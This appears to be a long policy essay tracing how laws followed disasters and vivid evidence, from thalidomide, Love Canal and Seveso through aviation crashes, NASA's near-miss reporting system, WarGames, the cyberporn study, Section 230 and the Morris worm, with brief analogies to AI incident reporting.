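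Kefauver later said that the bill had been losing momentum by the summer of 1962. In July he alerted the press to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. He did so to revive the bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The amendments became law in October.

For most Americans thalidomide was a near miss. The Food and Drug Administration never approved it, and the agency's history, *Part III*, calls the disaster "narrowly averted". But while the application was pending, the company Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in what counted as clinical trials. At least 207 of those patients were pregnant, and seventeen later reported having babies with deformities. These figures caused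 much of the outrage.

The 1962 law only partly matched the problem with thalidomide. Its best-known provision requires manufacturers to prove that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. It was also dangerous, and the agency had already kept it off the market under a 1938 law on drug safety. Other provisions were closer to the problem. Before 1962, a company could start selling a new drug if the agency did not act within 60 days, so a less careful reviewer could have let thalidomide through by doing nothing. The new law required the agency to approve each new drug before it went on sale. It also required doctors testing experimental drugs to obtain their patients' consent, with some exceptions. It did not control prices, which had been the aim of the original campaign.

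### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, stood next to a dump that held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste from the 1940s and 1950s. In the summer of 1976, after three years of heavy rain and snow, residents began complaining about chemicals pooling around them, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight Love Canal* (2022). The contamination had built up over decades, but it became a national event when New York's health commissioner declared an emergency on August 2, 1978. President Carter declared a second emergency within two weeks, and 239 families left their homes that year.

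A few months before the Love Canal crisis, Senator Edmund Muskie had proposed a law to deal with oil and chemical spills that left out waste dumps. The National Journal article *Love Canals by the thousands* describes how a fund first intended for oil spills at sea grew as alarm spread over Love Canal and similar sites. *Bill proposes hazardous waste cleanup fund* outlines Carter's version, which covered oil and chemical spills as well as dumps. The House approved the final bill, without the oil provisions, by 274 to 94 on December 3, 1980. Carter signed it eight days later, 28 months after New York declared an emergency at Love Canal.

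The Encyclopedia.com entry *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (1980)* says Congress passed the bill "virtually overnight" after the 1980 election, and reports that critics blame this haste for gaps in the law. The final text was a late compromise, but committees had held hearings in 1979, and the report on the U.S. Senate's *Environmental Emergency Response Act* (1980) was in print by July. Members still disagreed about how much to spend and who should pay. The Heritage Foundation's *Superfund Legislation* listed proposals ranging from $100 million to $4.1 billion, and objected that they would charge companies that were not necessarily responsible for the waste.

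The Superfund Act suited Love Canal well as a clean-up law. It created a $1.6 billion fund, 86 percent of it from taxes on the oil and chemical industries, and let the government sue companies that had dumped the waste. It did less for people who had fallen ill, because the final version left out a Senate plan to compensate victims. Congress was still addressing Love Canal in 1986, when its conference report on the Superfund renewal included a separate section on buying property there.

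One notorious dump was a poor guide to how much work a national programme would need. By December 1985 the government had spent about $1.5 billion and completed clean-ups at fewer than 10 of more than 1,000 acutely toxic sites. Ten months later the Los Angeles Times (1986) put the number of completed clean-ups at fewer than two dozen. Kahn cites a 2005 study by Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher that detected no greater rise in house prices around Superfund clean-ups than in areas whose dumps remained. Kahn suggests that buyers may not have trusted the government to remove the waste, so the result doesn't prove that the clean-ups were useless.

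### Seveso and its successors

On July 10, 1976, a reactor at the ICMESA chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous compound. The cloud exposed thousands of people and contaminated a large area, and some residents could not return for a long time. Almost six years later, on June 24, 1982, the European Community adopted a law on such accidents.

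There is little sign that a detailed proposal was ready in 1976. The formal procedure for *Council Directive 82/501/EEC of 24 June 1982* (Council of the European Communities, 1982) began only in 1979. A directive sets goals that member states must write their own laws to meet, and they had until January 1984 to do so. All the member governments had to agree to the directive, which probably explains some of the delay.

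The directive addressed accidents like Seveso more directly than the American law of 1986 addressed Bhopal. IEEP's *Major accident hazards* (2022) explains that the directive required steps to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, including safety reports, emergency plans and advice to the public on what to do in an accident.

The original Seveso Directive, however, covered chemical storage too narrowly. In 1986, water used to fight a fire at a Sandoz warehouse in Basel, Switzerland, washed mercury and pesticides into the Rhine and killed half a million fish. According to the European Commission's *Seveso II general presentation and explanation of requirements*, the Community amended the directive in 1987 and 1988, after Bhopal and Basel, partly to cover more storage. A new directive replaced it in 1996, and the EU extended that one after explosions at a fireworks depot in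 Enschede, in the Netherlands, in 2000 and a fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, in 2001. *The Seveso Directive* (2019), published by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, describes the changes as responses to these further accidents. The current version, Seveso III, dates from 2012.

It is hard to tell how many accidents these laws have prevented. Companies' reports identified about 130 major accidents in roughly the first decade. From 2019 to 2022 the average was just under 22 a year, according to EU Reporter. By then the EU had more members and the rules covered more sites, so the higher rate does not mean that plants became more dangerous. The recent accidents did less damage than those in the previous reporting period, but governments still had problems with inspections, testing emergency plans for areas outside the plants, and keeping the public informed.

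## How did aviation turn crashes and near misses into rules?

Aviation has had specialist crash investigators for decades, whereas no independent federal agency had the job of finding out why American chemical plants leaked when Congress passed the chemical right-to-know law in 1986. Aviation investigators publish their findings, so lawmakers can know the cause of a crash before they vote. This helped after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but much less after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York. Congress had the investigators' report on the Buffalo crash for six months before passing a law whose central requirement the report did not support. Aviation also has a way of learning from near misses that doesn't depend on a crash or a new law.

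### The Grand Canyon collision

On the morning of June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided at about 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews had left the controlled airways to fly more direct routes. *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, an account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, reports that by about 10:13 a controller in Salt Lake City had position reports showing both aircraft at the same altitude and due to cross the same line at 10:31. The rules did not require the controller to warn them. In clear weather, outside controlled airspace, pilots were supposed to see and avoid each other. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, and it made no recommendations.

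Specialists had worried about such a collision for years. The United States had eighty mid-air collisions between 1950 and 1955, though none involved two large airliners. A committee had drawn up a plan for modern air traffic control in 1948, but budget cuts and a dispute between military and civilian officials over navigation equipment held it back. In 1955 the Harding Report warned that the need for better traffic management had become critical. President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan the improvements in February 1956, four months before the collision. House hearings on the federal role in aviation had also begun by the time of the collision (FAA, 2022).

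The collision brought these plans funding and urgency. Officials settled the navigation dispute in August 1956, and Congress passed the Airways Modernization Act a year later. The FAA account says Eisenhower signed it "as a result of the collision", which gives too little credit to the Harding Report.

Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, but Congress did not create one that year. In the spring of 1958, military jets collided with airliners twice within a month, and the first collision, near Las Vegas, killed 49 people. The FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* describes Eisenhower's June 13 message asking Congress to act quickly. He signed the Federal Aviation Act ten weeks later. *Air Law*, a law review comment on the Act, concluded that it had taken several air disasters to get Congress to act.

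The Act moved responsibility for air safety from a weak, poorly funded branch of the Commerce Department to a new agency whose head reported to the president. Unified control of military and civilian flights responded directly to the collisions of 1958. It responded less directly to the Grand Canyon collision, where both aircraft were civilian and the main things missing were long-range radar and controllers with a duty to use it. These took years to provide. In December 1960, another TWA airliner and another United airliner collided over New York, and 134 people died.

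### Colgan Air 3407

On February 12, 2009, a turboprop operated by Colgan Air, a regional airline flying under Continental's name, crashed into a house near Buffalo, killing all 49 people on board and one person on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last minute in *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010). The pilots let the aircraft get too slow. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns that the wings are about to lose lift, or stall. He should have let the nose drop to regain speed, but he pulled back. The aircraft stalled, and a safety device activated three times to push the nose down while he resisted it.

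Just under eighteen months later, on August 1, 2010, President Obama signed the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act. Its best-known provision requires every airline co-pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes at least 1,500 hours of flying. Previously only captains needed one, and regional airlines commonly hired co-pilots with as few as 250 hours.

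| | Captain | First officer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours when Colgan hired them | 618 (his own figure) | 1,470 |
| Flight hours at the time of the crash | 3,379 | 2,244 |
| Certificate at the time of the crash | Airline transport pilot | Commercial pilot |

Both pilots had far more than 1,500 hours when they crashed, and the captain already held the certificate. If the rule had existed earlier, Colgan could have hired the first officer after another 30 hours of flying. The rule would have kept Colgan from hiring the captain in 2005, which is the best argument that it fits the crash. The investigators found that he had not built a good foundation in instrument flying early in his career.

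Whether more flight hours would have helped depends on the kind of flying. The first officer had flown mostly as an instructor around Phoenix, Arizona. When Colgan hired her, she had spent only six of her 1,470 hours flying by instruments in real cloud or poor visibility. Minutes before the crash, on an approach through icing conditions, she told the captain she had never seen such conditions before joining the airline. The 1,500-hour rule includes minimums for night and instrument flying, but a pilot can still log most of the hours in good weather.

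In the 46 findings reprinted in *Colgan Findings* (2022), the NTSB criticised stall training that did not teach pilots to recover from a full stall, weak monitoring of airspeed, and record-keeping that hid the captain's history of failed tests. It also found that fatigue probably impaired both pilots. It did not find that either pilot had too few flying hours. At a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety* (2010), NTSB chair Deborah Hersman said that the captain's mistake, trying to override a safety device, was common. According to Colgan's training pilots, about 75 percent of pilots who encountered the device in training did the same.

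### Why 1,500 hours?

Congress did not choose the 1,500-hour minimum out of haste or for lack of facts. The victims' families had become effective lobbyists, and the NTSB had promised them a report before the first anniversary of the crash. Hersman said the agency had not completed both a public hearing and a major investigation within a year for more than fifteen years. The NTSB adopted the report on February 2, 2010, and lawmakers responded by calling for the 1,500-hour minimum, according to AVweb's *Colgan Air, FAA, Lawmakers Respond To NTSB Findings*.

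The Air Line Pilots Association had lobbied Congress for better-qualified pilots long before the crash, according to Perkinson (2026) in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, written for the union. Congress could also easily adopt the 1,500-hour figure because captains already had to meet it. Specifying good stall training in a statute is much harder. William Voss, who headed the Flight Safety Foundation, said at the time that he understood the intent but was not sure the requirement would have the desired effect.

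The Act's other rules addressed the Colgan crash far more directly than its flight-hour requirement did, but few people outside the industry have heard of them. Perkinson lists provisions on pilot records, tighter limits on duty hours, and training to recover from upsets such as stalls. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (November 2013) required airlines to teach stall recovery and monitoring and to provide remedial training.

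In *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the FAA estimated that requiring first officers to hold the certificate, with its hours requirement, would cost $6.4 billion, and listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The agency itself added a new training course and a qualification for each aircraft type, which it expected to cost $313 million and bring $577 million in safety benefits. It also used the discretion Congress had left it to let former military pilots qualify with 750 hours and aviation graduates with 1,000 or 1,250, which reduced the estimated cost by $2.3 billion.

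### The case for the rule

Defenders point to the safety record. Perkinson reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the twenty years before the law, and a 99.8 percent fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. The improvement is real, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show which reform caused it, because the same Act also changed training, rest and record-keeping. The period also ends just before January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington and 67 people died. Pilots' hours had little to do with that crash, but it shows how much a fatality rate can depend on the end date when fatal crashes are so rare.

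The Air Current, an aviation news service, sees little evidence linking flight hours to accidents, but suggests that the rule may have helped pilots resist commercial pressure. Pilots who are hard to replace can refuse to fly when ill or exhausted with less risk to their job. The Colgan first officer had earned $15,800 the year before. She had travelled overnight from Seattle, and said in the cockpit that if she called in sick she would have to put herself in a hotel. First-year first officers at regional airlines averaged about $93 an hour in 2024, up from $52 in 2021, according to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. But pay rose while airlines were competing for pilots after the pandemic, so it's hard to say how much the rule contributed.

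More direct evidence gives the 1,500-hour rule little support. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes the FAA's accident office as finding "little relationship" between the requirement and accidents. Among pilots hired after the law, those with 1,500 hours or fewer needed less extra training than those with more. Their aviation degrees may explain this, since graduates can qualify with fewer hours, but the result is still some evidence against the view that hours are what matters.

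The 1,500-hour rule has survived anyway. AVweb's *FAA Denies Republic Airways 1,500-Hour Exemption Petition* reports that the FAA refused to let Republic hire graduates of its own academy with fewer hours, saying this would harm safety. President Trump later nominated Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, to run the FAA. In June 2025 Bedford would not commit to keeping the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025). By December, as head of the agency, he told senators he supported it. An official who relaxed the rule would have to defend that decision to the victims' families, and again after any later crash.

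### The 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Both planes were new Boeing 737 MAXs. On each flight, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

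The United States grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash and did not let it fly again until November 2020. In the meantime, Indonesian investigators published their final report, and an international panel of regulators reviewed how the FAA had certified the aircraft. The NTSB examined Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an MCAS failure. The House Transportation Committee investigated for eighteen months. Its September 2020 report described a 2012 simulator test that Boeing had not told the FAA about, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee also criticised the FAA for delegating much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Congress had encouraged more delegation in an Act that President Trump signed 24 days before the Lion Air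 crash.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, as part of a large spending bill. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it might fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and the Act forbids managers to interfere with them. Safety assessments must use realistic assumptions about how pilots react. Each provision addresses a specific finding by the investigators, and the disclosure requirement would have covered MCAS.

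Congress could wait because the aircraft were grounded. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had let them keep flying and reminded pilots of the emergency procedure. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A long investigation produces a better statute, but a regulator must also be able to act quickly to protect people in the meantime.

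The law also had limits. One provision barred the FAA, after December 2022, from approving new airliner designs that lacked a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two further versions of the 737 MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them but required other safety improvements. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. The law mostly dealt with how the FAA approves designs, but this fault arose in how Boeing built the aircraft.

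### Separating investigation from blame

Congress set up the NTSB in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation and made it fully independent in 1974. An agency that writes the rules, or checks that airlines follow them, may be reluctant to find that its own work contributed to a crash. The NTSB does neither job, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as an airline. It also has no power to punish anyone, and litigants cannot use its accident reports in lawsuits for damages over the same accident. International rules likewise make prevention the sole purpose of air accident investigations, and exclude apportioning blame or liability.

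Investigators still rely on the people who know most about the aircraft. The Senate Commerce Committee record lists six formal participants in the Colgan investigation, including the FAA and the pilots' union, and more than 60 organisations that helped. Investigations are not completely separate from blame, because the NTSB has to name a "probable cause", which for Colgan was the captain's response to the stall warning. Senator Byron Dorgan complained that newspapers had reduced a report of more than 300 pages to "pilot error".

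The NTSB's greatest weakness is that it can only make recommendations. In 2005, after a landing accident in Memphis, it urged the FAA to make airlines give extra training and supervision to pilots who repeatedly failed tests. The FAA issued a notice encouraging airlines to do this voluntarily. The captain in the Colgan crash had repeatedly failed tests, but at the NTSB's hearing, the FAA's chief inspector for the airline said he had not known the notice existed. The FAA issued a binding rule in 2013, eight years after the recommendation and four years after the crash, which killed 50 people.

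### Reporting a near miss

At the 2010 hearing, senators asked how many pilots flew without proper sleep. Margaret Gilligan of the FAA said that most were fit to fly, citing the low number of accidents. Senator Jim DeMint pointed out that this showed only that there were few accidents. A hazard can exist for years before it kills anyone, and the people best placed to notice it may have broken a rule themselves.

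The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA flight 514 descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controllers had understood the approach clearance differently. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it to their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

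The FAA launched a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power over pilots and a good reputation for research, to run it. NASA began collecting reports in April 1976 and has since received more than two million.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report to NASA. They describe what happened and put their contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They send back the strip, stamped with the date, as proof of reporting, and keep no copy. Before the report enters a public database, they remove the names of people and companies and make vague any dates or other details that could identify someone. But NASA passes reports of crimes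 and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

People who report safety problems to NASA get two kinds of protection. An FAA regulation stops the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, except for crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will still record the violation, but will waive the fine or suspension if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no FAA violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a strong personal reason to report their mistakes, but can't use a report to avoid punishment for reckless flying.

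When a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, NASA alerts the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer, which decides what to do because NASA cannot order a fix. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter and searches the database for patterns on request. Rules take longer, and reports rarely produce one on their own. NASA researchers used early reports to study how distractions led crews into error. In 1981, after several crashes involving distracted crews, the FAA banned non-essential conversation and tasks below 10,000 feet. The Colgan pilots broke this rule on their final approach.

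The system depends on trust, so NASA's separation from the FAA is important. It also helps that airlines make millions of flights a year, with at least two trained people in the cockpit who can recognise a near miss and describe it in terms other professionals understand. Confidentiality matters just as much for data that aircraft record automatically. The NTSB wanted every airline to analyse this data for hazards, but warned that these programmes would be viable only if the data stayed confidential. The law did not then guarantee confidentiality if airlines had to share the data with the FAA. An AI company deciding whether to publish an incident faces different risks from a pilot who could lose a licence.

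The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. NASA warns that they are voluntary and that some groups know the system better or are more willing to use it, so a problem may look worse in one place only because more people there report it. The immunity offer adds another bias, because pilots have most reason to report the mistakes they think the FAA will detect. A hundred reports show that a problem happened at least about a hundred times, but not how many times in total, and a fall in reports may mean safer flying or just less reporting. Airlines had their own confidential reporting programmes by 2010, yet Gilligan told the senators that she had not asked whether those reports showed a trend in fatigue. Even if she had, the reports could not have shown what share of pilots flew tired. The FAA would have needed something like the anonymous survey of all pilots that DeMint proposed.

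## What happened when internet laws rested on a film, a disputed study or a test of the network?

When Congress wrote its first computer laws, the vivid evidence came from a Hollywood thriller, an undergraduate's survey of online pornography, and a program that escaped its author's control, rather than from anything like an aviation accident report. All three resemble AI test incidents more than a plane crash does, because staged tests are also fictional, critics dispute the design of some of them, and a test breach is also an experiment gone wrong. But the film and the survey did less to produce laws than people often assume.

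### WarGames and the 414s

In *WarGames*, which opened on June 3, 1983, a teenager dials into the computer that controls the US nuclear arsenal, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a third world war. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David. *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Jerz's Literacy Weblog, 2016) quotes the journalist Fred Kaplan, according to whom Reagan asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later Vessey answered that "the problem is much worse than you think". In a talk summarised by the Modern War Institute, Kaplan traced NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers that Reagan signed in 1984, to this question. Many members of Congress thought the directive gave the National Security Agency too much power over civilian computers, and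 Congress cut that power back in the Computer Security Act of 1987.

The film soon had a real counterpart in the 414s, a group of young people in Milwaukee named after the local area code. They had used home computers to enter systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York. They had named an account at Los Alamos "Joshua", after the password in *WarGames*. A House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman held three days of hearings on computer security that September and October. Its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), records that members watched a clip from the film and then questioned Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group. Patrick told a congressman that he had first wondered whether this was ethical "once the FBI knocked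 at my door."

The hearings also corrected the impression the film gave. Los Alamos had been using a password printed in the manufacturer's manual, which nobody had changed when the system was installed. Patrick told members that common sense would prevent most break-ins, without million-dollar security. The subcommittee concluded that the greatest threat came from authorized users, though the press concentrated on outsiders. Donn Parker, a consultant who had collected 1,100 cases of computer crime, said that nobody had valid statistics on how common it was.

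Floyd Clarke of the FBI gave the most useful testimony for anyone drafting a statute. He identified a gap in the law that was real, whatever anyone thought of the film. Glickman asked him whether deliberately entering someone else's computer without permission was a crime. "Not necessarily," Clarke said. If the intruder did no damage and took no information, there might be no federal offence.

### The bills that came first

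Congress had known about computer crime for years before *WarGames* opened. In 1976 its auditors reported 69 cases in federal programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a bill the following year, and a modified version in the next Congress. According to *Computer Crime* (1986), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, one of the main obstacles was concern that the bill gave the federal government too much jurisdiction. Bill Nelson, who had helped pass a computer crime law in Florida in 1978, took up Ribicoff's idea when he reached the US House. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on his bill in September 1982, more than eight months before the film opened.

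Interest grew quickly after the summer of 1983. In October, Education Week (1983) reported on a Senate bill by Paul Trible to make unauthorised access to most computers a federal crime, and on a House bill by Ron Wyden to set up a commission on computer crime against small businesses. The 98th Congress (1983–84) considered at least ten measures. The Office of Technology Assessment said publicity about hackers was part of the motivation to "finally take action", but complained that people had exaggerated the importance of teenage hackers.

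In October 1984, Congress passed a bill by William Hughes by attaching it to a large spending measure in the last hours of the session. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2020) notes that the House report cited *WarGames* when explaining why the country needed such a law. The House report included a statement from Telenet, a commercial data network, that the film was realistic about how a personal computer could dial other computers and get into them. The House was therefore relying on the film's believable depiction of break-ins, not on the plot in which a schoolboy almost starts a nuclear war.

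Hughes built the offence around trespass rather than computer fraud, with trespass meaning access to certain kinds of information without permission. That may be the clearest trace of the hacker stories in the Act, since the 414s were trespassers who took no money. The Act made unauthorised access a felony if the information was classified, and a misdemeanour if it belonged to the federal government or was a financial record. In negotiations with the Senate, Hughes lost two sections that would have protected many private computers, so the Act could cover a break-in like the one at Los Alamos but not the one at Sloan-Kettering.

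Congress closed much of that gap in 1986 with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which passed by voice vote. It covered crimes involving computers in more than one state, and made it an offence to damage data if this cost the victims $1,000 or could affect someone's medical care. It also banned trafficking in passwords.

The film's effect can't be separated from that of the 414s, because both became news in the same summer. Kalat's *Nervous System* credits the 414s for the hearings. They also seem more important to the statute, because they had real victims and exposed a gap in the law. The film probably helped turn the 414s, a group of Milwaukee teenagers, into a national story. Together, the film and the 414s help explain why Congress acted in 1984 after failing to do so for seven years, though neither can explain why computer crime was on its agenda.

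### How the hacking law grew

Most criticism of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act concerns how it later expanded. Congress amended it repeatedly, and the amendments tended to add offences or protect more computers. Courts now treat practically any device connected to the internet as a "protected computer", and Berris points out that this can include a fitness tracker.

The Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" and people who have permission but exceed it. Prosecutors argued that people could exceed their permission just by using a computer for a purpose its rules forbade. In 2008 they charged Lori Drew over a fake MySpace profile used to bully a girl who then killed herself. A judge threw out the case in 2009 because it would have made it a crime to breach a website's terms of service. In 2011 prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic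 articles in bulk through MIT's network. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the trial, and his case became the best-known argument for narrowing the Act.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The justices held, six to three, that he had not broken the Act, because it covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Van Buren v. United States*, 2021). The Court warned that on the government's reading, "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) gives the Court's example of an employee who sends a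 personal email from a computer meant only for work. Mann's *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* describes the case as the Court's first serious look at the statute, which was by then over thirty years old.

The first version of the Act that Congress passed after *WarGames* was so narrow that the Justice Department complained it made prosecutions difficult. Amendments and ambitious prosecutors broadened the law later, so it would be unfair to blame the film for its breadth.

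### A study that arrived after the vote

Marty Rimm was an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University when he did a study of online pornography that the *Georgetown Law Journal* published in 1995. *Time* made it the cover story of its issue dated July 3. On June 26, Senator Charles Grassley praised the "remarkable study" on the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995), he said researchers had surveyed 900,000 images and found that 83.5 percent of all photographs on the internet were pornographic.

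Grassley had combined two different figures. Most of the roughly 900,000 items, which included written descriptions and pictures, came from adult bulletin boards that customers dialled directly and usually paid to use. The 83.5 percent referred to pictures in certain discussion groups on Usenet, a system for public messages. Time's *Online Erotica* itself reported that pornographic images made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and that Usenet accounted for about 11.5 percent of internet traffic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a third of 1 percent of internet traffic, which is a crude estimate because messages vary in size, but far below 83.5 percent.

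Critics detailed the study's flaws within weeks. The R Street Institute's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* recounts that Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), compared it to surveying adult bookshops in Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. *Time* published a second article in July acknowledging the doubts. In EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Declan McCullagh blamed the magazine's "uncritical acceptance" of the study for the study reaching Congress. 21stC's *Cyberporn study* blamed the law journal for giving an undergraduate's paper credibility. Rimm gave interviews for a couple of weeks and then disappeared from public view, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2015), the reporter who wrote the cover story.

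On June 14, twelve days before Grassley's speech, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add Senator James Exon's Communications Decency Act to a large telecommunications bill. The dates therefore don't support the account, often given, that a bogus study produced an internet censorship law.

A blue folder of explicit pictures had more to do with the result. A few weeks earlier, Exon's proposal had seemed dead because the chairman of the Commerce Committee intended to set it aside. Exon then asked a friend to download some of the most explicit pictures available online, put printouts in the folder, and invited senators to look through them at his desk. Time reported that few senators wanted to vote against the proposal on live television after that. Patrick Leahy had offered an alternative that would have required a study of the internet before Congress imposed new rules. Thaler wrote in *From the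 Senate floor* (1995) that the Act was based more on fear than on a wish to protect children.

Accounts conflict over whether Exon had seen Rimm's study. In 2015, Elmer-DeWitt counted him among the senators who had seen the findings. But in his own 1995 article, Elmer-DeWitt described only the friend's downloads and predicted an uproar once politicians "get hold of" the study. Even if Exon saw the study early, the pictures, rather than the study, seem to have moved his colleagues. The pictures were real, but Exon had chosen them for their shock value, and they didn't show how often children came across anything similar.

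The study's clearest use in Congress was to support Grassley's own bill, S. 892, which received a hearing in July but never became law.

### A court ruling and Section 230

The House was considering a different problem, raised by a lawsuit. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board about money. The firm sued for libel, and in May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was legally a publisher of the message, like a newspaper printing a letter, because it screened its boards for offensive content. In 1991 a federal judge had treated CompuServe, which did no such screening, more like a bookshop that couldn't be expected to know what was in every book.

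Together, the rulings penalised a company for trying to keep its service clean. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who had sponsored the small-business bill in 1983, wrote an amendment to reverse the New York decision. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 on August 4, a month after *Time*'s cover story. But that day the House also accepted some criminal provisions on indecency as part of a larger package. Negotiators kept both Exon's approach and the Cox–Wyden amendment in the final telecommunications law, which President Clinton signed on February 8, 1996.

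The amendment became Section 230. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote. A second clause protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Cox and Wyden wrote Section 230 as an alternative to government censorship, although it is usually described as part of the Communications Decency Act.

### Reno v. ACLU

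Exon's part of the law made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" material to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where children could see it. The penalty was up to two years in prison. The American Civil Liberties Union and others sued on the day Clinton signed it.

A trial court in Philadelphia then did much of the fact-finding that Leahy had wanted Congress to do first. The judges made 410 findings of fact about how the internet worked and how people used it, and the two sides had agreed on most of them. The judges found that users seldom came across sexual material by accident.

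On June 26, 1997, the Supreme Court struck down the indecency and display provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. Seven justices joined the main opinion, and the other two would have saved only part of the law. Congress had not defined its key terms, and websites had no practical way to check a visitor's age, so the rules would have suppressed much that adults had a right to read. The government could not show that milder measures would fail. The Court also noted that Congress had held no hearings on these provisions. It quoted Leahy, who complained at *Cyberporn and Children* (1995), the Senate Judiciary Committee's later hearing on Grassley's bill, that the Senate had "never once had a hearing" before it voted. Section 230 was not at issue and remained in force.

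### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the internet. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread quietly and did not design it to destroy anything. To avoid overloading a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. But an administrator could have blocked it by making the computer falsely report a copy, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven.

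The worm copied itself onto already infected machines one time in seven, which was far too often, and the copies piled up until the machines slowed down or crashed. A friend of Morris's sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so congested that they arrived too late to help. The usual estimate is that the worm hit 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time, though that number was always a rough guess.

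Within weeks the Defense Department's research agency had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon to coordinate the response to future incidents. Like NASA's reporting system for pilots, the centre could issue warnings but could not punish anyone. Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 Act, and a jury convicted him in 1990. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. In 1991 the court ruled that it only had to prove that he had intentionally accessed computers without authorisation and that damage had followed, so a researcher whose experiment caused unintended damage could be guilty of a crime.

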